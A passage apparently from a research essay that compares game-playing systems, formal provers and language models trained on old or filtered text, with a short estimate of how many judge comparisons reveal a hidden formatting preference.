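The table compares the three kinds of system, assuming that the prover has read only formal mathematics and that modern people or models judge the language model.

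| | Game-player | Prover | Language model with old or filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | None | Formal mathematics at most | Billions of words by and about people |
| Task content | Rules and positions | Choice of theorems, notation | Prompts, often by modern writers or models |
| Order of tasks | Mostly its own play | What people find hard, unless automated | The designer's choice |
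| Reward | Follows from the rules | Follows from logic and the checking program | A judge's preferences |
| Revisions | Settings that improve play | Theorems kept or dropped, limits on proofs | Filters, judges, example answers |
| Hidden by a narrower reward | Nothing, if the reward is the plain result | Almost nothing, since one pass reveals a flaw | Fine detail of the judge's taste |
| Usefulness given up | Everything except the game | Everything except proofs | Modern knowledge, most programming |

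A narrower reward can hide much only in the language model's case, and there it protects details far better than broad habits. Suppose the judge strongly prefers one of eight equally likely formatting styles, such as lists or short answers, and follows that preference in 70% of comparisons. Each comparison then gives at most 1 − H₂(0.7), or about 0.12, bits about the preference. Identifying it takes three bits, so an ideal learner needs at least 25 comparisons on average. Training on a judge's preferences normally uses thousands. A designer who stopped after two dozen might keep the preference hidden, but the model would have learned very little about following instructions.
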